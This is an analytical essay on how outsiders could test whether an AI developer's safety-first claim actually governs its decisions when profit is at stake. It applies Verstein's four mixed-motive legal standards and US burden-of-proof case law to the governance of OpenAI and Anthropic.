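# Testing whether a safety mission still governs decisions once profit is at stake

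## What is being tested, and who tests it

Many organisations have a mission that can cost them money, and outsiders sometimes need to know whether an organisation made a decision for its mission or for money. Courts face a similar question when an employer says it dismissed a worker for lateness and the worker blames a complaint about unsafe machinery. Tax authorities, charity regulators and accident investigators face versions of it too. The question now also applies to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), because some of them make a safety-first claim, which is a public statement that safety outranks their commercial aims. A list of a company's decisions cannot show whether this claim is true, because the claim is about the reasons behind them.

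In an invented example, a company has a model ready to launch on 1 March, but its testers want another month to finish checking whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. A rival plans to launch in mid-March, and the sales department estimates that waiting would cost $200 million. The launch date alone wouldn't show whether safety governed the choice, because the company might wait only because its servers were late, or launch on time because its managers honestly believed the remaining tests would find nothing. Better evidence would be a contemporaneous record, such as minutes and emails written in February before anyone had a decision to defend, and the company's answers on other occasions when its testers asked for more time.

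The example is a useful test only because it is a conflict case, one where safety and profit pointed to different actions. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said much the same about the AI developer Anthropic in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), saying the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has described its own position as free of such conflicts. In *Built to benefit everyone*, an account of its 2025 restructuring, it wrote that the new structure ensures that its mission and its commercial success "advance together". When they do, outsiders cannot tell which of the two the company is following.

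### Motive, intent, purpose and effect

Motive is the reason someone acted, and intent is what they meant to do. If the invented company's chief executive postpones the launch, her intent is to delay it, but her motive could be worry about a biological weapon or about late servers.

An organisation's purpose is the end it exists to serve, usually as stated in its founding documents. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as building and looking after advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's "long-term benefit". People can found a company for that purpose and still take a particular decision for the money. The effect of a decision is what follows from it, whatever the reason for it. A month's delay for the sake of the servers gives testers as much extra time as a month's delay for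 safety, and if they find a dangerous fault in that time, the public is just as much safer.

Lawyers treat purpose and motive more loosely. Drafters of tax statutes often write "purpose" where they mean motive, and judges infer motive from effect when they have little other evidence.

A recent decision shows how much the four can differ. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a stock market listing that year. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported his reason, which was that, given what was happening with safety, it was an "ill-advised moment to go public". A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI's makers were moving irresponsibly fast. The intent and effect of Altman's decision are clear. The motive is less clear, because he also said that OpenAI would list when the business was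 ready, and a business that is not ready gives up little by citing safety. By November the company was also working on a private funding round of about $30 billion, partly to strengthen its finances in case the listing slipped again, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026). Altman's reason may still be true, but the delay is weak evidence for it, since OpenAI probably gave up less by waiting than a company short of cash would have.

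### What "safety comes first" can mean

People who make or hear a safety-first claim can have different promises in mind, and conduct that breaks one may be consistent with another.

The strictest version of the claim is that safety always takes priority over profit above a set threshold of risk. Safety frameworks, which are developers' published rules on which risks require which safeguards before they train, use or release a model, commonly take this form. Releasing even one model above the threshold without the required safeguards contradicts the claim, however much money was at stake. Below the threshold, a developer may decide entirely on profit, so rushing the launch of a low-risk product doesn't contradict the claim. The weakness of this version is that a company can move the threshold. If it raises the threshold in the week a valuable model reaches it, the company has technically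 followed its rules, and a tester would then have to ask why the threshold was raised.

A company may instead mean that safety weighs more than profit. Let H be the harm, in dollars, that it expects another month of tests to prevent, and P the profit it expects to lose by waiting. A company that gives safety w times the weight of profit should wait whenever w × H is greater than P. The claim that safety weighs more requires only that w be above 1. Suppose P is $200 million. If the company estimated H at $250 million, launching on time contradicts the claim. If it estimated H at $20 million, launching on time contradicts the claim only if w is above 10, and a company that never stated its w can reply that it was lower. A single decision will therefore seldom refute this version of the claim. A tester would need the company's own estimates for many decisions, and would look for cases where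 it accepted a large expected harm to avoid losing a small expected profit.

In the loosest sense, a safety mission governs decisions if safety is one consideration among several. Almost no outcome contradicts that claim. Disproving it requires showing that nobody considered safety, or that the people in charge considered it only for show after they had made up their minds.

Anthropic's legal duty is of this loosest kind. The company is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. Its registration statement lists three things to balance: the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its public benefit purpose. The experts ABC News quoted thought this left the company wide leeway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argued that Anthropic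 plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing so that it sounds to investors like a normal company. If he is right, the company is making a softer claim to investors than to the public, and a tester would have to decide which claim to hold it to.

OpenAI's directors are under a stricter rule, at least on paper. On safety and security issues, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

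### Who judges motive, and how sure they must be

Several kinds of official body already investigate motive. They differ in what they can force people to hand over and in their standard of proof, or how sure they must be before reaching a finding. The table outlines the position in the United States.

| Body | A typical question of motive | What it can compel | How sure it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
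| Civil courts | Did the employer dismiss her because she reported a hazard? | Documents, and sworn answers to the other side's lawyers | More likely than not; for fraud, many states require "clear and convincing" evidence, a good deal stronger |
| Tax authorities (the Internal Revenue Service, IRS) | Did he run the horse farm to make a profit or as a hobby? | Books, records and testimony, by a summons that a federal court can enforce | More likely than not if the dispute reaches court, where the taxpayer usually carries the burden; clear and convincing if the IRS alleges fraud |
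| State attorneys general, who supervise charities | Did the directors sell the charity's assets for their own gain? | Records and testimony; in a negotiation, changes to the deal | More likely than not in court; no fixed standard when deciding whether to object |
| Consumer regulators (the Federal Trade Commission) | Did the company believe what it told customers? | Documents, written answers and testimony | "Reason to believe" to bring a case; more likely than not to win it |
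| Accident investigators (the National Transportation Safety Board) | Why did the operator run the risk? | Testimony and physical evidence, by subpoena | No courtroom standard; the board states a "probable cause" |

Criminal courts set the highest standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt. They usually have to establish intent, and prosecutors offer motive as supporting evidence. Accident investigators have the most freedom because they do not decide who pays, and US law bars lawyers from using the transportation board's report in a suit for damages. Consumer regulators can often ignore motive, since a claim that misleads reasonable customers breaks the law even if the company believed it. A safety-first claim is an exception because it is a statement about the company's motives, so a regulator has to examine those motives to check whether the claim is true.

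The attorney general's role is the least familiar, and it matters most for OpenAI. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review of OpenAI's plans in October 2024, hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, and finished a little over a year later. She obtained a list of commitments in return for not objecting. She announced no finding about why OpenAI wanted to restructure, and she did not need one, because her power to object gave her enough leverage to get the commitments.

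Companies also commission their own inquiries. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than worries about AI safety, though Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that people still dispute what happened. A private reviewer cannot subpoena anyone and depends on what witnesses choose to hand over.

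None of these bodies would ordinarily hear the case of the invented launch, because if the model turns out to be harmless, there is no accident to investigate and no injured person to sue. Even when a court does take a case, a judge who is quite sure that profit played some part in a decision may still need a rule for how large a part is too large, and the standard of proof doesn't provide one.

### How money entered OpenAI and Anthropic

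OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money to train its models. *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* reports that Microsoft put in $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024. In return, Microsoft was to receive a share of future profits, capped at 100 times its initial investment, but no seat on the nonprofit's board. Investors supplied another $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI became a more ordinary company with no cap on profits.

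OpenAI's first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, the company announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* quotes Altman's explanation for dropping the cap. He said it had suited a time when one developer looked likely to dominate but no longer suited "a world of many great AGI companies" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). He did not mention the $6.6 billion in that explanation. The restructuring went through in October 2025, and the business became a PBC called OpenAI Group under the nonprofit, which is now called the OpenAI Foundation.

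The foundation owns 26% of the shares in OpenAI Group and Microsoft about 27%, but the foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Ebrahim therefore confuses ownership with control in concluding that the nonprofit has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control. The overlap between the two boards is a better reason to doubt the foundation's control. When Ebrahim wrote, in early 2026, all the foundation's directors except Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board without a vote.

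OpenAI also changed the written statement of its mission. US charities must describe their mission in an annual tax return, and the IRS can use the description to judge whether a charity still deserves its exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compared the returns for 2016 to 2024. In the earliest, OpenAI gave its goal as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and spoke of helping the world build safe AI. In the 2022 return it added the word "safely", so that the aim became AI that "safely benefits humanity". In the 2024 return, which became public in November 2025, it cut the whole passage to one sentence, which says the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". That sentence contains neither "safely" nor the phrase about financial return. *OpenAI changed its mission statement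 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that "safely" had been in every earlier return, but the texts in the same article contain the word only for 2022 and 2023, though some mention of safe AI had been there from the start.

Ebrahim thinks the deletion signals that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety. OpenAI's explanation, which Gioino also quotes, is that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". The company's Charter gives this explanation some support. The short sentence closely follows the Charter, a statement of principles published in 2018, long before the restructuring, and the Delaware Department of Justice announcement includes a commitment that OpenAI Group will use those principles in carrying out its mission. But the old wording disappeared from a return that OpenAI filed around the time it was completing a deal with investors, and the phrase about financial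 return had become hard to reconcile with that deal. The two texts show that the wording changed but not why, and the drafts and emails of whoever prepared the return would be better evidence of the reason than either side's interpretation.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is a public benefit corporation and has never been a charity. Its unusual feature is the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose a growing share of its directors. The original terms gave them one of five seats, rising to three as time passed or the company raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They now have the power to fill four of seven seats.

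CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share and raised a record $81.3 billion. The listing brought in outside shareholders but gave them little say. A special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. That would make the trust a check on outside investors more than on the founders. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI had filed preliminary papers in June. OpenAI now expects to be ready to list in 2027.

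Anyone testing motive also has to know whose motive to test, and that differs between OpenAI and Anthropic. At OpenAI, an internal group assesses a new model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive or a stand-in decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that the committee had two members in October 2026. But Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic's managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

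## Four legal standards for mixed motives

US courts have long had to judge how large a part a bad motive may play in a decision, in cases about racial prejudice, spite and the wish to silence critics. Verstein (2018), in *The Jurisprudence of Mixed Motives*, compared how more than thirty areas of law deal with this problem. His model allows for over a thousand possible standards, but he found that courts in nearly all of these areas use one of four.

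### Verstein's model

The model describes a decision that someone took for one or two reasons. The motive the law permits has a strength of A, and the suspect motive, whose influence the court is testing, has a strength of B. Verstein assigns a strength of 1 to a motive that, on its own, would have been just enough to make the person act. If an employer notices that a worker is often late but does nothing about it, his motive for acting is weaker than 1. If he dismisses her only for lateness, his motive is stronger than 1.

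The strengths add up, and the person acts when A + B is greater than 1. Two motives can therefore produce an action together even when each is too weak to do so alone. Verstein imagines an employer who could overlook either a worker's absences or his ethnicity, but who dismisses him because of the two combined. When the total is below 1, the person doesn't act, so a court has nothing to judge. Verstein accepts that real thinking may not work by addition, but uses addition to keep the explanation simple.

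Earlier scholars often ranked decisions along a single line, from least to most discriminatory. A decision's place on that line can show how strong the prejudice was compared with the legitimate reason, but not whether either was strong enough to produce the decision. Verstein needs two numbers because some legal standards depend on the motives' relative strength and others on whether one motive was enough.

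### The standards as conditions on A and B

Under the any-motive standard, a decision fails if the suspect motive played more than a trivial part, that is, if B > q, where q is the level below which a motive is trivial. US health law is about this strict on kickbacks. A company may pay an agent to find tenants for its rooms, but it is a crime to pay the agent to find patients whose treatment will be funded by Medicare, a public insurance programme. If one payment brings in people who will be both tenants and patients, the whole payment is illegal, even if the company would have made it for the tenants alone.

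Verstein's own version makes no allowance for trivial motives, so his q is in effect zero, and he has a good argument for this. Suppose q is 0.1, and a manager dismisses a worker with A at 0.95 and B, the prejudice, at 0.08. The prejudice is trivial, yet without it the worker would still have a job, because 0.95 is not enough. An any-motive standard with an allowance would clear this manager, while the but-for standard would not, even though lawyers regard it as harder on the worker. Someone testing a company probably still has to make some allowance, since people in business rarely decide anything without some thought of money.

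Under the but-for standard, a decision fails only if it would have been different without the suspect motive. Taking B away leaves A, so the decision fails if A < 1. Courts apply this standard when a public employer punishes free speech. In Mt. Healthy (1977), a school district dismissed a teacher both for speaking out and for making obscene gestures at students. The Supreme Court held that the district would win if it would have dismissed him for the gestures alone.

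Under the primary-motive standard, courts judge a decision by its stronger motive, so it fails if B > A. They use this standard when legislatures redraw electoral districts. A legislature may draw the lines to protect its sitting members but not to isolate racial minorities, and when it has done both, judges ask which aim predominated. Most of tax law works similarly.

The sole-motive standard is the easiest for a decision-maker to meet, because a decision fails only if it had no permitted motive at all (A = 0). For example, the US Constitution forbids retroactive punishment, so Congress cannot stop convicted people's social security benefits solely to punish them. But the law stands if Congress also wanted, even slightly, to save money. Katz (2018), in *A Rosetta Stone for Causation*, a response to Verstein, mentions a variant that disregards a trivial permitted motive, so a decision fails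 if A < q.

Some areas of law combine two standards. In US cases about race or sex discrimination at work, the employee can establish a violation under the any-motive standard. The employer can then limit what it owes by proving that it would have made the same decision without the prejudice. This same-decision defence applies the but-for standard, with the burden of proof on the employer.

### Four dismissals

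Suppose an employer fires four workers who had each been late and had each complained about unsafe machinery. Lateness is the permitted motive, anger at the complaint is the suspect one, and q is 0.1.

Ana was late most days, and her manager would have dismissed her for that alone, although her complaint also annoyed him. Ben's lateness irritated his manager, who dismissed him only because he also complained. Carla's manager would have dismissed her for either her lateness or her complaint alone, but his fury at the complaint was the stronger motive. Dev was late only once.

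| Worker | A | B | Any-motive (fails if B > q) | But-for (fails if A < 1) | Primary-motive (fails if B > A) | Sole-motive (fails if A < q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.3 | 0.4 | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Ben | 0.7 | 0.6 | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Carla | 1.2 | 1.5 | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Dev | 0.05 | 1.1 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A dismissal fails if the worker can successfully challenge it. On the stricter reading of the sole-motive standard, A must be exactly zero. Even Dev would lose on that reading, because his one late morning makes A greater than zero.

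Ben's dismissal fails the but-for standard, because his lateness, at 0.7, was not enough without the anger. It passes the primary-motive standard, because lateness was still the stronger motive. Carla's dismissal passes the but-for standard but fails the primary-motive standard. Neither standard is always stricter than the other, so a lawyer who confuses them can prove the wrong thing.

Verstein's example is *Hunter v. Underwood*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. Alabama's constitution took the vote away from people convicted of crimes of "moral turpitude". The rule seems to have been meant to exclude both Black voters and poor voters, including many whites. The Court chose the but-for standard, so it should have asked whether Alabama would have adopted the rule only to exclude poor people. Alabama's lawyers repeatedly argued that the lawful motive was at least as strong as the unlawful one, a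 comparison that matters only under the primary-motive standard. The Court ruled against the state although the trial court had never established how strong the lawful motive was. Verstein concludes that the justices either misapplied their standard or described it badly.

### Overdetermined decisions

Carla's dismissal was overdetermined, meaning that either the anger or her lateness alone would have led to it. But-for reasoning fails in such cases because it counts a motive as a cause only if the decision would have been different without it. Carla would have been dismissed without the anger and also without the lateness, so by this test neither caused her dismissal. The same problem arises in accident law when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone.

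In practice, courts apply the but-for test only to the suspect motive, so the employer wins. It doesn't matter how angry Carla's manager was. The dismissal would pass whether B was 1.5 or 15, as long as A was above 1. An employer with a strong prejudice is therefore safe if it also has many genuine complaints about the worker on file.

Verstein (2018), in *The Failure of Mixed Motives Jurisprudence*, calls the wide acceptance of the but-for standard the most important failure in this part of the law. Eyer (2021) has nearly the opposite worry about discrimination cases, that few judges even ask whether a decision would have turned out differently had the person been white, male or of a majority religion. Both can be right. The but-for question cannot detect decisions like Carla's, but it does detect decisions like Ben's, where a modest suspect motive changed the outcome, and courts that never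 ask it may miss those.

How much that matters depends on why someone is asking. If a court wants to compensate Carla for the harm the manager's anger caused, the but-for standard is defensible, because she would have lost the job anyway. But if her colleagues want to know what the manager will do to the next person who complains, they need to know how strong his anger was, since that person may never be late. People who test a safety-first claim are mostly in the colleagues' position, because they want to know what the company will do when safety is expensive. A past decision that safety and profit both supported can pass the but-for standard without showing them that.

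### What the model leaves out

Verstein counts only conscious motives, meaning reasons that the person takes to be guiding the decision. Suppose a manager thinks only about lateness but notices it more in workers who complain. His B is zero, so he passes every standard. This is a serious gap for companies. An executive whose shares will rise after a launch may honestly judge the risks to be small, and the model does not account for the effect of the shares on her judgment.

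The model also allows only two motives. When there are more, Verstein usually adds up the permitted motives and the suspect ones separately, but he admits that this may not always be appropriate. Suppose a company has three reasons for a decision, each with a strength of 0.4. The total is 1.2, and removing any one leaves 0.8, so each reason made the difference and none was primary. If two of the three are commercial, say revenue and the wish to beat a rival, adding them gives 0.8 against 0.4, and the decision fails the primary-motive standard. If they are counted separately, neither is stronger than the permitted reason, and the decision passes. Someone has to choose how to group the reasons before applying the standard, and that choice can determine the result.

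Nobody can measure the strengths of motives, either. Katz objects that Verstein hardly justifies treating motives as quantities. That a motive is or isn't enough to produce an action does not by itself show that motives come in amounts. Katz then offers a justification himself. Judges treat motives as causes and reason about them as they do about physical weights, and it makes little sense to ask whether a weight was enough unless weights come in amounts. But he also points out that motives have no units, and that there is no good way to examine one person's mind, let alone a group's.

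In his reply, *Who Cares About the Cult of Ptolemy?*, Verstein (2018) calls the numbers a "tractable metaphor". Writing that B is 1.3 and A is 1.1 means only that each motive was enough by itself and that the suspect one, B, was stronger. Read this way, the model avoids the objection but is less useful than it looks, because it can sort decisions only after someone has established by other means which motives were sufficient and which was stronger.

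### Whether courts can use the standards

Verstein thinks courts avoid questions of motive more than they need to. He argues that only the primary-motive standard requires a judge to weigh both motives. Under the any-motive standard, the judge looks for the suspect motive and can stop on finding it. Under the sole-motive standard, the judge looks only for a permitted motive, and under the but-for standard, the judge considers only whether the permitted motive was enough on its own. Verstein imagines an employer who admits dismissing someone partly out of hostility to military service. The but-for standard governs such cases, so the judge could exclude evidence of humiliating incidents and incriminating emails and hear evidence only about the legitimate reason.

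This is persuasive for the sole-motive standard but less so for the but-for standard. Verstein writes that most of the standards spare courts from predicting what would have happened without one of the motives. But he defines a motive as sufficient if it would have led to the same result without the others, so deciding whether A was above 1 requires that prediction. He also concedes that evidence about one motive is sometimes the best evidence about the other. If a judge excluded the furious emails in Carla's case, the court would lose a good reason to doubt that her manager cared about lateness at all.

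The any-motive standard requires less, but courts have struggled to define it. In discrimination cases, the usual wording is that prejudice was a "motivating factor". Almost ten thousand federal opinions use the term, and Verstein found no clear and authoritative definition in any of them. He infers from the results that it covers any suspect motive, however small. *Causation in Civil Rights Legislation* (2021) argues that courts and legislatures reject the test as a standard of causation because it is ambiguous and does not reflect actual cause and effect.

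Workers have also had less success in court than the standard's wording would suggest. According to *Making Too Much of Too Little?*, an article in the Arizona Law Review, this is so even though "a smidgeon of bias" should in theory be enough for a violation. One likely reason is that workers still have to prove the bias. Verstein's claim describes what a court must decide under each standard better than it describes how easily the court can decide it.

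### When safety is a reason against acting

In nearly all of these cases both motives favour the same act, as lateness and anger both push the manager towards dismissal. The model applies unchanged to a company when safety and money also favour the same decision, as they may have when OpenAI delayed its stock market listing. If either motive would have been enough alone, the delay was overdetermined.

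In a conflict case such as the invented launch, the company has a commercial reason to go ahead, and its testers' worry is a safety reason not to. This requires a third number, S, for the strength of the safety reason against launching. B is now the strength of the profit motive, and A is the strength of any permitted reason in favour of launching, such as hospitals waiting to use the model. The company launches when A + B − S is greater than 1. If A is 0.2, B is 2 and S is 0.6, the total is 1.6, so the company launches.

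An outcome is more informative when the motives oppose each other. Carla's dismissal shows only that the two motives together were enough, not which was stronger. A launch over the testers' objection shows that the reasons for launching outweighed the safety reason, and if profit was the only substantial reason to launch, that profit outweighed safety. But the launch doesn't show whether the company gave safety too little weight, because the risk may have been tiny. Each of the four standards deals with that differently.

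Under the any-motive standard, the launch fails if profit had more than trivial weight in a decision where safety was at stake. Profit's weight of 2 is far above q, so the launch fails. This standard is more demanding than any of the three usual meanings of "safety comes first", since even the strictest of them lets a company consider money as long as it doesn't change the result. It is closer to a sole-interest rule, a duty to consider only one interest. OpenAI's directors are under roughly this duty on safety issues. Directors under such a rule could breach it by weighing the lost profit, even if they then decided to wait.

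A launch fails the but-for standard if the company would have waited had there been no money in launching. Without B, the total is A − S, so the launch fails if A − S is less than 1. Here it is −0.4, so the launch fails. This standard matches the claim that safety always takes priority over profit above a set threshold of risk, because a company that keeps that promise decides such cases as if launching would earn nothing. The standard makes sense only above the threshold, because most commercial products would never launch if nobody could make money from them.

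However, a company with a public mission can pass the but-for standard by convincing a tester that the benefit to patients was worth 1.8 rather than 0.2. A − S is then 1.2, and the launch passes no matter how strong the profit motive was. A developer whose stated mission is to benefit humanity can offer such a reason for almost any launch. The tester would have to check whether people in the company gave that reason before the decision, and whether they had ever launched anything for that reason when there was no money to be made.

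The primary-motive standard needs the most adjustment. Under a direct comparison of B with S, nearly every profitable launch that anyone had objected to would fail, including launches by a company that gives safety ten times the weight of profit but faces a very small risk. To test a claim that safety weighs more than profit, it is fairer to compare the weights. The launch then fails if profit was the only reason for it and the company's own estimate of the harm was larger than the profit at stake, because the company gave a dollar of harm less weight than a dollar of profit.

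The sole-motive standard matches the loosest claim, that safety is one consideration among several. The launch fails only if safety had trivial weight or none, meaning S was below q. With S at 0.6, the launch passes. S measures how much the safety concern influenced the people who decided, not how dangerous the model was, so if they filed the testers' warning without reading it, S was zero even if the danger was grave.

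These versions still cover only things that a company did. Under Verstein's model, nobody is liable when the total is below 1, because nobody has acted. Katz would include these cases in any full list of standards, since a suspect motive can be present there too, and for a safety mission he is probably right. A company can neglect safety by doing nothing, such as when it turns down a $5 million safety test because of the cost. Safety is then the reason for acting and profit the reason against. A tester can treat the refusal as a decision and apply the same standards to it, but only after learning that somebody proposed the test.

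## How courts prove the real reason for a decision

After deciding how much influence a suspect motive may have on a decision, a court must still determine how much it actually had. Judges cannot observe motives, so they make one side prove what would have happened without the suspect motive, and they look for signs that the stated reason is false. When they review a government agency's decision, they also disregard reasons that the agency gave only after making it.

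### Who has to prove what would have happened

Fred Doyle taught in Mt. Healthy, Ohio, on short contracts. In little more than a year he argued with a colleague, who slapped him, quarrelled with cafeteria staff over a helping of spaghetti, called some students "sons of bitches" and made obscene gestures to two girls. In February 1971 he told a radio station about the principal's memo on teachers' dress, and the station reported it as news. About a month later the school board decided not to renew his contract. When Doyle asked why, the superintendent wrote that Doyle lacked tact, and gave the radio call and the gestures as examples.

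Doyle's call to the station was protected free speech, and the letter showed that it had influenced the board, so a trial judge ordered the board to take him back. Justice Rehnquist (1977), writing for the Supreme Court in *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle*, objected that this could leave a teacher better off than if he had never called. A board that was about to drop a poor teacher would have to keep him simply because its members also had the call in mind when they decided.

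Rehnquist set out two steps instead. The employee must show that the protected conduct was a motivating factor in the decision. If he does, the employer must show that it would more likely than not have made the same decision without that conduct. This is the same-decision defence. The case went back to the lower courts, where the board won under this test, although Doyle had won under the earlier one on the same incidents and the same letter.

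The Supreme Court brought the defence into sex discrimination law in Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins (1989). Ann Hopkins was the only woman among 88 candidates for partnership at an accounting firm. Partners complained that she was harsh with staff, which was a permitted reason to hold her back, but one also advised her to walk, talk and dress more femininely. Once she had shown that such stereotypes played a part, the firm had to prove that it would have made the same decision without them. It failed, and the trial judge ordered the firm to make her a partner. Under the main opinion, an employer also cannot rely on a good reason that did not motivate it at the time.

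Under that ruling, an employer that proved the defence owed nothing. Congress changed this for cases about race, sex, religion or national origin in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. An employer now breaks the law if any of its motives was discriminatory, and proving the defence only spares it from paying damages or reinstating the worker. A court can still declare the violation, order the employer to stop, and make it pay the worker's legal fees.

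Congress did not clearly extend this arrangement to other claims, and the Supreme Court refused to do so. In Gross v. FBL Financial Services (2009), it held that workers who allege age discrimination must prove they would have kept the job but for their age, and the burden never moves to the employer. In University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar (2013), it applied the same but-for standard to workers who allege that their employers punished them for complaining about discrimination. A woman who claims that her employer denied her a promotion because of her sex, and then fired her for complaining, therefore has to meet two different tests in one trial.

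Congress made it harder for employers to defend against retaliation claims by people who report corporate fraud. Trevor Murray wrote research for clients of the bank UBS and had to certify that it was independent. He told his supervisor that two traders were pressing him to slant it. As Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) recounts, the supervisor told him to write what the business line wanted, and eventually recommended removing him despite a recent strong performance review. UBS dismissed Murray about a month after he reported the pressure a second time. Murray had to show only that his reporting contributed to the dismissal. UBS then had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. The jury found that UBS had not proved this and awarded Murray $903,300.

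An appeals court threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jurors that Murray had to prove retaliatory intent, meaning something like hostility towards him for reporting. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that an employer breaks the law if it treats a worker worse because he reported fraud, even if it bears him no grudge. The distinction between the reason for a decision and hostility also matters for a safety mission, since managers can launch a model for the money without any hostility towards the people who want to test it.

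The table shows how much these rules matter in Ben's case. His manager dismissed him for lateness, but would have kept him if he had not also complained. Jurors cannot know this for certain. Suppose they are sure the complaint played a part, and must estimate the chance that the manager would have dismissed Ben anyway. Courts put no figure on "clear and convincing", so the 75% threshold in the table is an assumption.

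| Who must prove what | 40% | 50% | 65% | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker proves the suspect motive changed the outcome (Gross, Nassar) | Ben wins | Ben loses | Ben loses | Ben loses |
| Employer proves the same decision was more likely than not (Mt. Healthy, Price Waterhouse) | Ben wins | Ben wins | Ben loses | Ben loses |
| The same, but the defence only limits what the employer owes (1991 Act) | Ben wins | Ben wins | Ben wins, no damages | Ben wins, no damages |
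| Employer proves the same decision by clear and convincing evidence (fraud whistleblowers) | Ben wins | Ben wins | Ben wins | Ben loses |

Moving the burden of proof from the worker to the employer changes only the 50% column. That column matters because jurors will often be near 50% when there is little evidence either way, and the employer usually holds the files that could persuade them. Poor records therefore help the employer under the Gross rule and hurt it under the Mt. Healthy rule.

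All of this assumes that jurors can answer the question. In Murray's trial, they sent the judge a note asking whether "UBS" meant the person who made the final decision or anyone who had contributed to it, even by declining to defend him. The judge had told them that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit vacated the verdict again because that wording was too broad. For example, a whistleblower's report may lead a company to consult lawyers before dismissing him, which affects how the dismissal happens without necessarily helping to cause it. According to Murray's petition to the Supreme Court, *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2025), eight appeals courts use the definition that the Second Circuit rejected. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*),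 so the verdict remained vacated more than a decade after Murray's dismissal.

The 1991 rule also gives a divided jury an easy compromise. Jurors who want to punish the employer and jurors who want to clear it can agree that prejudice played a part and that the worker would have lost the job anyway. No juror may have reached that second conclusion by weighing the evidence. A panel reviewing an AI company could compromise in the same way by reporting that profit influenced a launch but that the company would have launched anyway.

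If a tester showed that profit influenced a launch date, the same-decision defence would require the company to prove that it would have launched that day with no money at stake. Under the whistleblower version, the company would need stronger evidence than a plausible story, such as a launch date that its safety staff had accepted before anyone calculated the cost of waiting.

### Signs of a pretext

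Few employers write letters as frank as the one Doyle received. When a worker has only indirect evidence, courts usually follow three steps from McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green (1973). McDonnell Douglas, an aircraft maker, had laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic, who then joined protests against its employment practices. When he applied for a new mechanic's job, the company rejected him, citing his part in illegal demonstrations.

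Green first had to show that he belonged to a racial minority, that he was qualified for an open job, that the company rejected him, and that it went on looking for people with his qualifications. These facts rule out the most common innocent explanations, such as a lack of vacancies. The employer then has to state a legitimate reason but doesn't have to prove it. Finally, the worker has to show that this reason is a pretext. Unlike in Doyle's case, the burden of proof stays with the worker throughout.

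A court that disbelieves the stated reason for a decision still doesn't know the real one. In St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks (1993), a halfway house said it had dismissed a Black supervisor for breaking rules. The trial judge didn't believe this, but thought the man's boss might have disliked him for personal reasons unrelated to race. The Supreme Court held that the judge could rule for the employer. In Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing (2000), a company said it had dismissed a 57-year-old for keeping careless timekeeping records, and he produced evidence that the records were accurate. The Court held that a jury may infer age discrimination from the basic case and the false reason together, without further proof. Courts may therefore infer an illegal motive from a false explanation, but they don't have to. Similarly, a developer that falsely says it delayed a model for safety may be hiding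 a technical failure rather than a commercial motive.

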